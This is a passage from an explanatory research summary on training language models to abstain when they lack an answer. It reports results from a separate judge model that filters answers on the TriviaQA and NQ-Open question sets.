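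Other work gives mixed evidence on whether models that learn to abstain also do so on unfamiliar data. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which also uses reinforcement learning, reports better abstention on two datasets not used in training, including SelfAware. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained on example responses struggle to abstain in new domains.

The hardest case is a fact that the model itself lacks, such as a birthday that its training text mentions only once. The question is complete, so nothing in its wording shows that the model lacks the answer. Terven and colleagues studied this case with a second method, which leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a separate copy to judge its answers. They trained the copy on 8,000 answers, each marked right or wrong, to quiz questions from the TriviaQA collection. They then compared the copy with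 a filter that used the original model's confidence.

On new TriviaQA questions, the trained judge let through answers to 30.9%, compared with 20.2% for the filter, and the share of wrong answers among them fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Because it let through more answers with fewer errors, the judge had become better at telling which answers were right. On NQ-Open, a collection of questions that people typed into a search engine, it again beat the filter but scored worse than a program that abstains every time. Some of the shortfall may come from the grading, which accepted only answers that matched a listed one. Any shortfall that the grading doesn't explain means the judge was overconfident on NQ-Open, even though these were also short factual questions answered by the same model.
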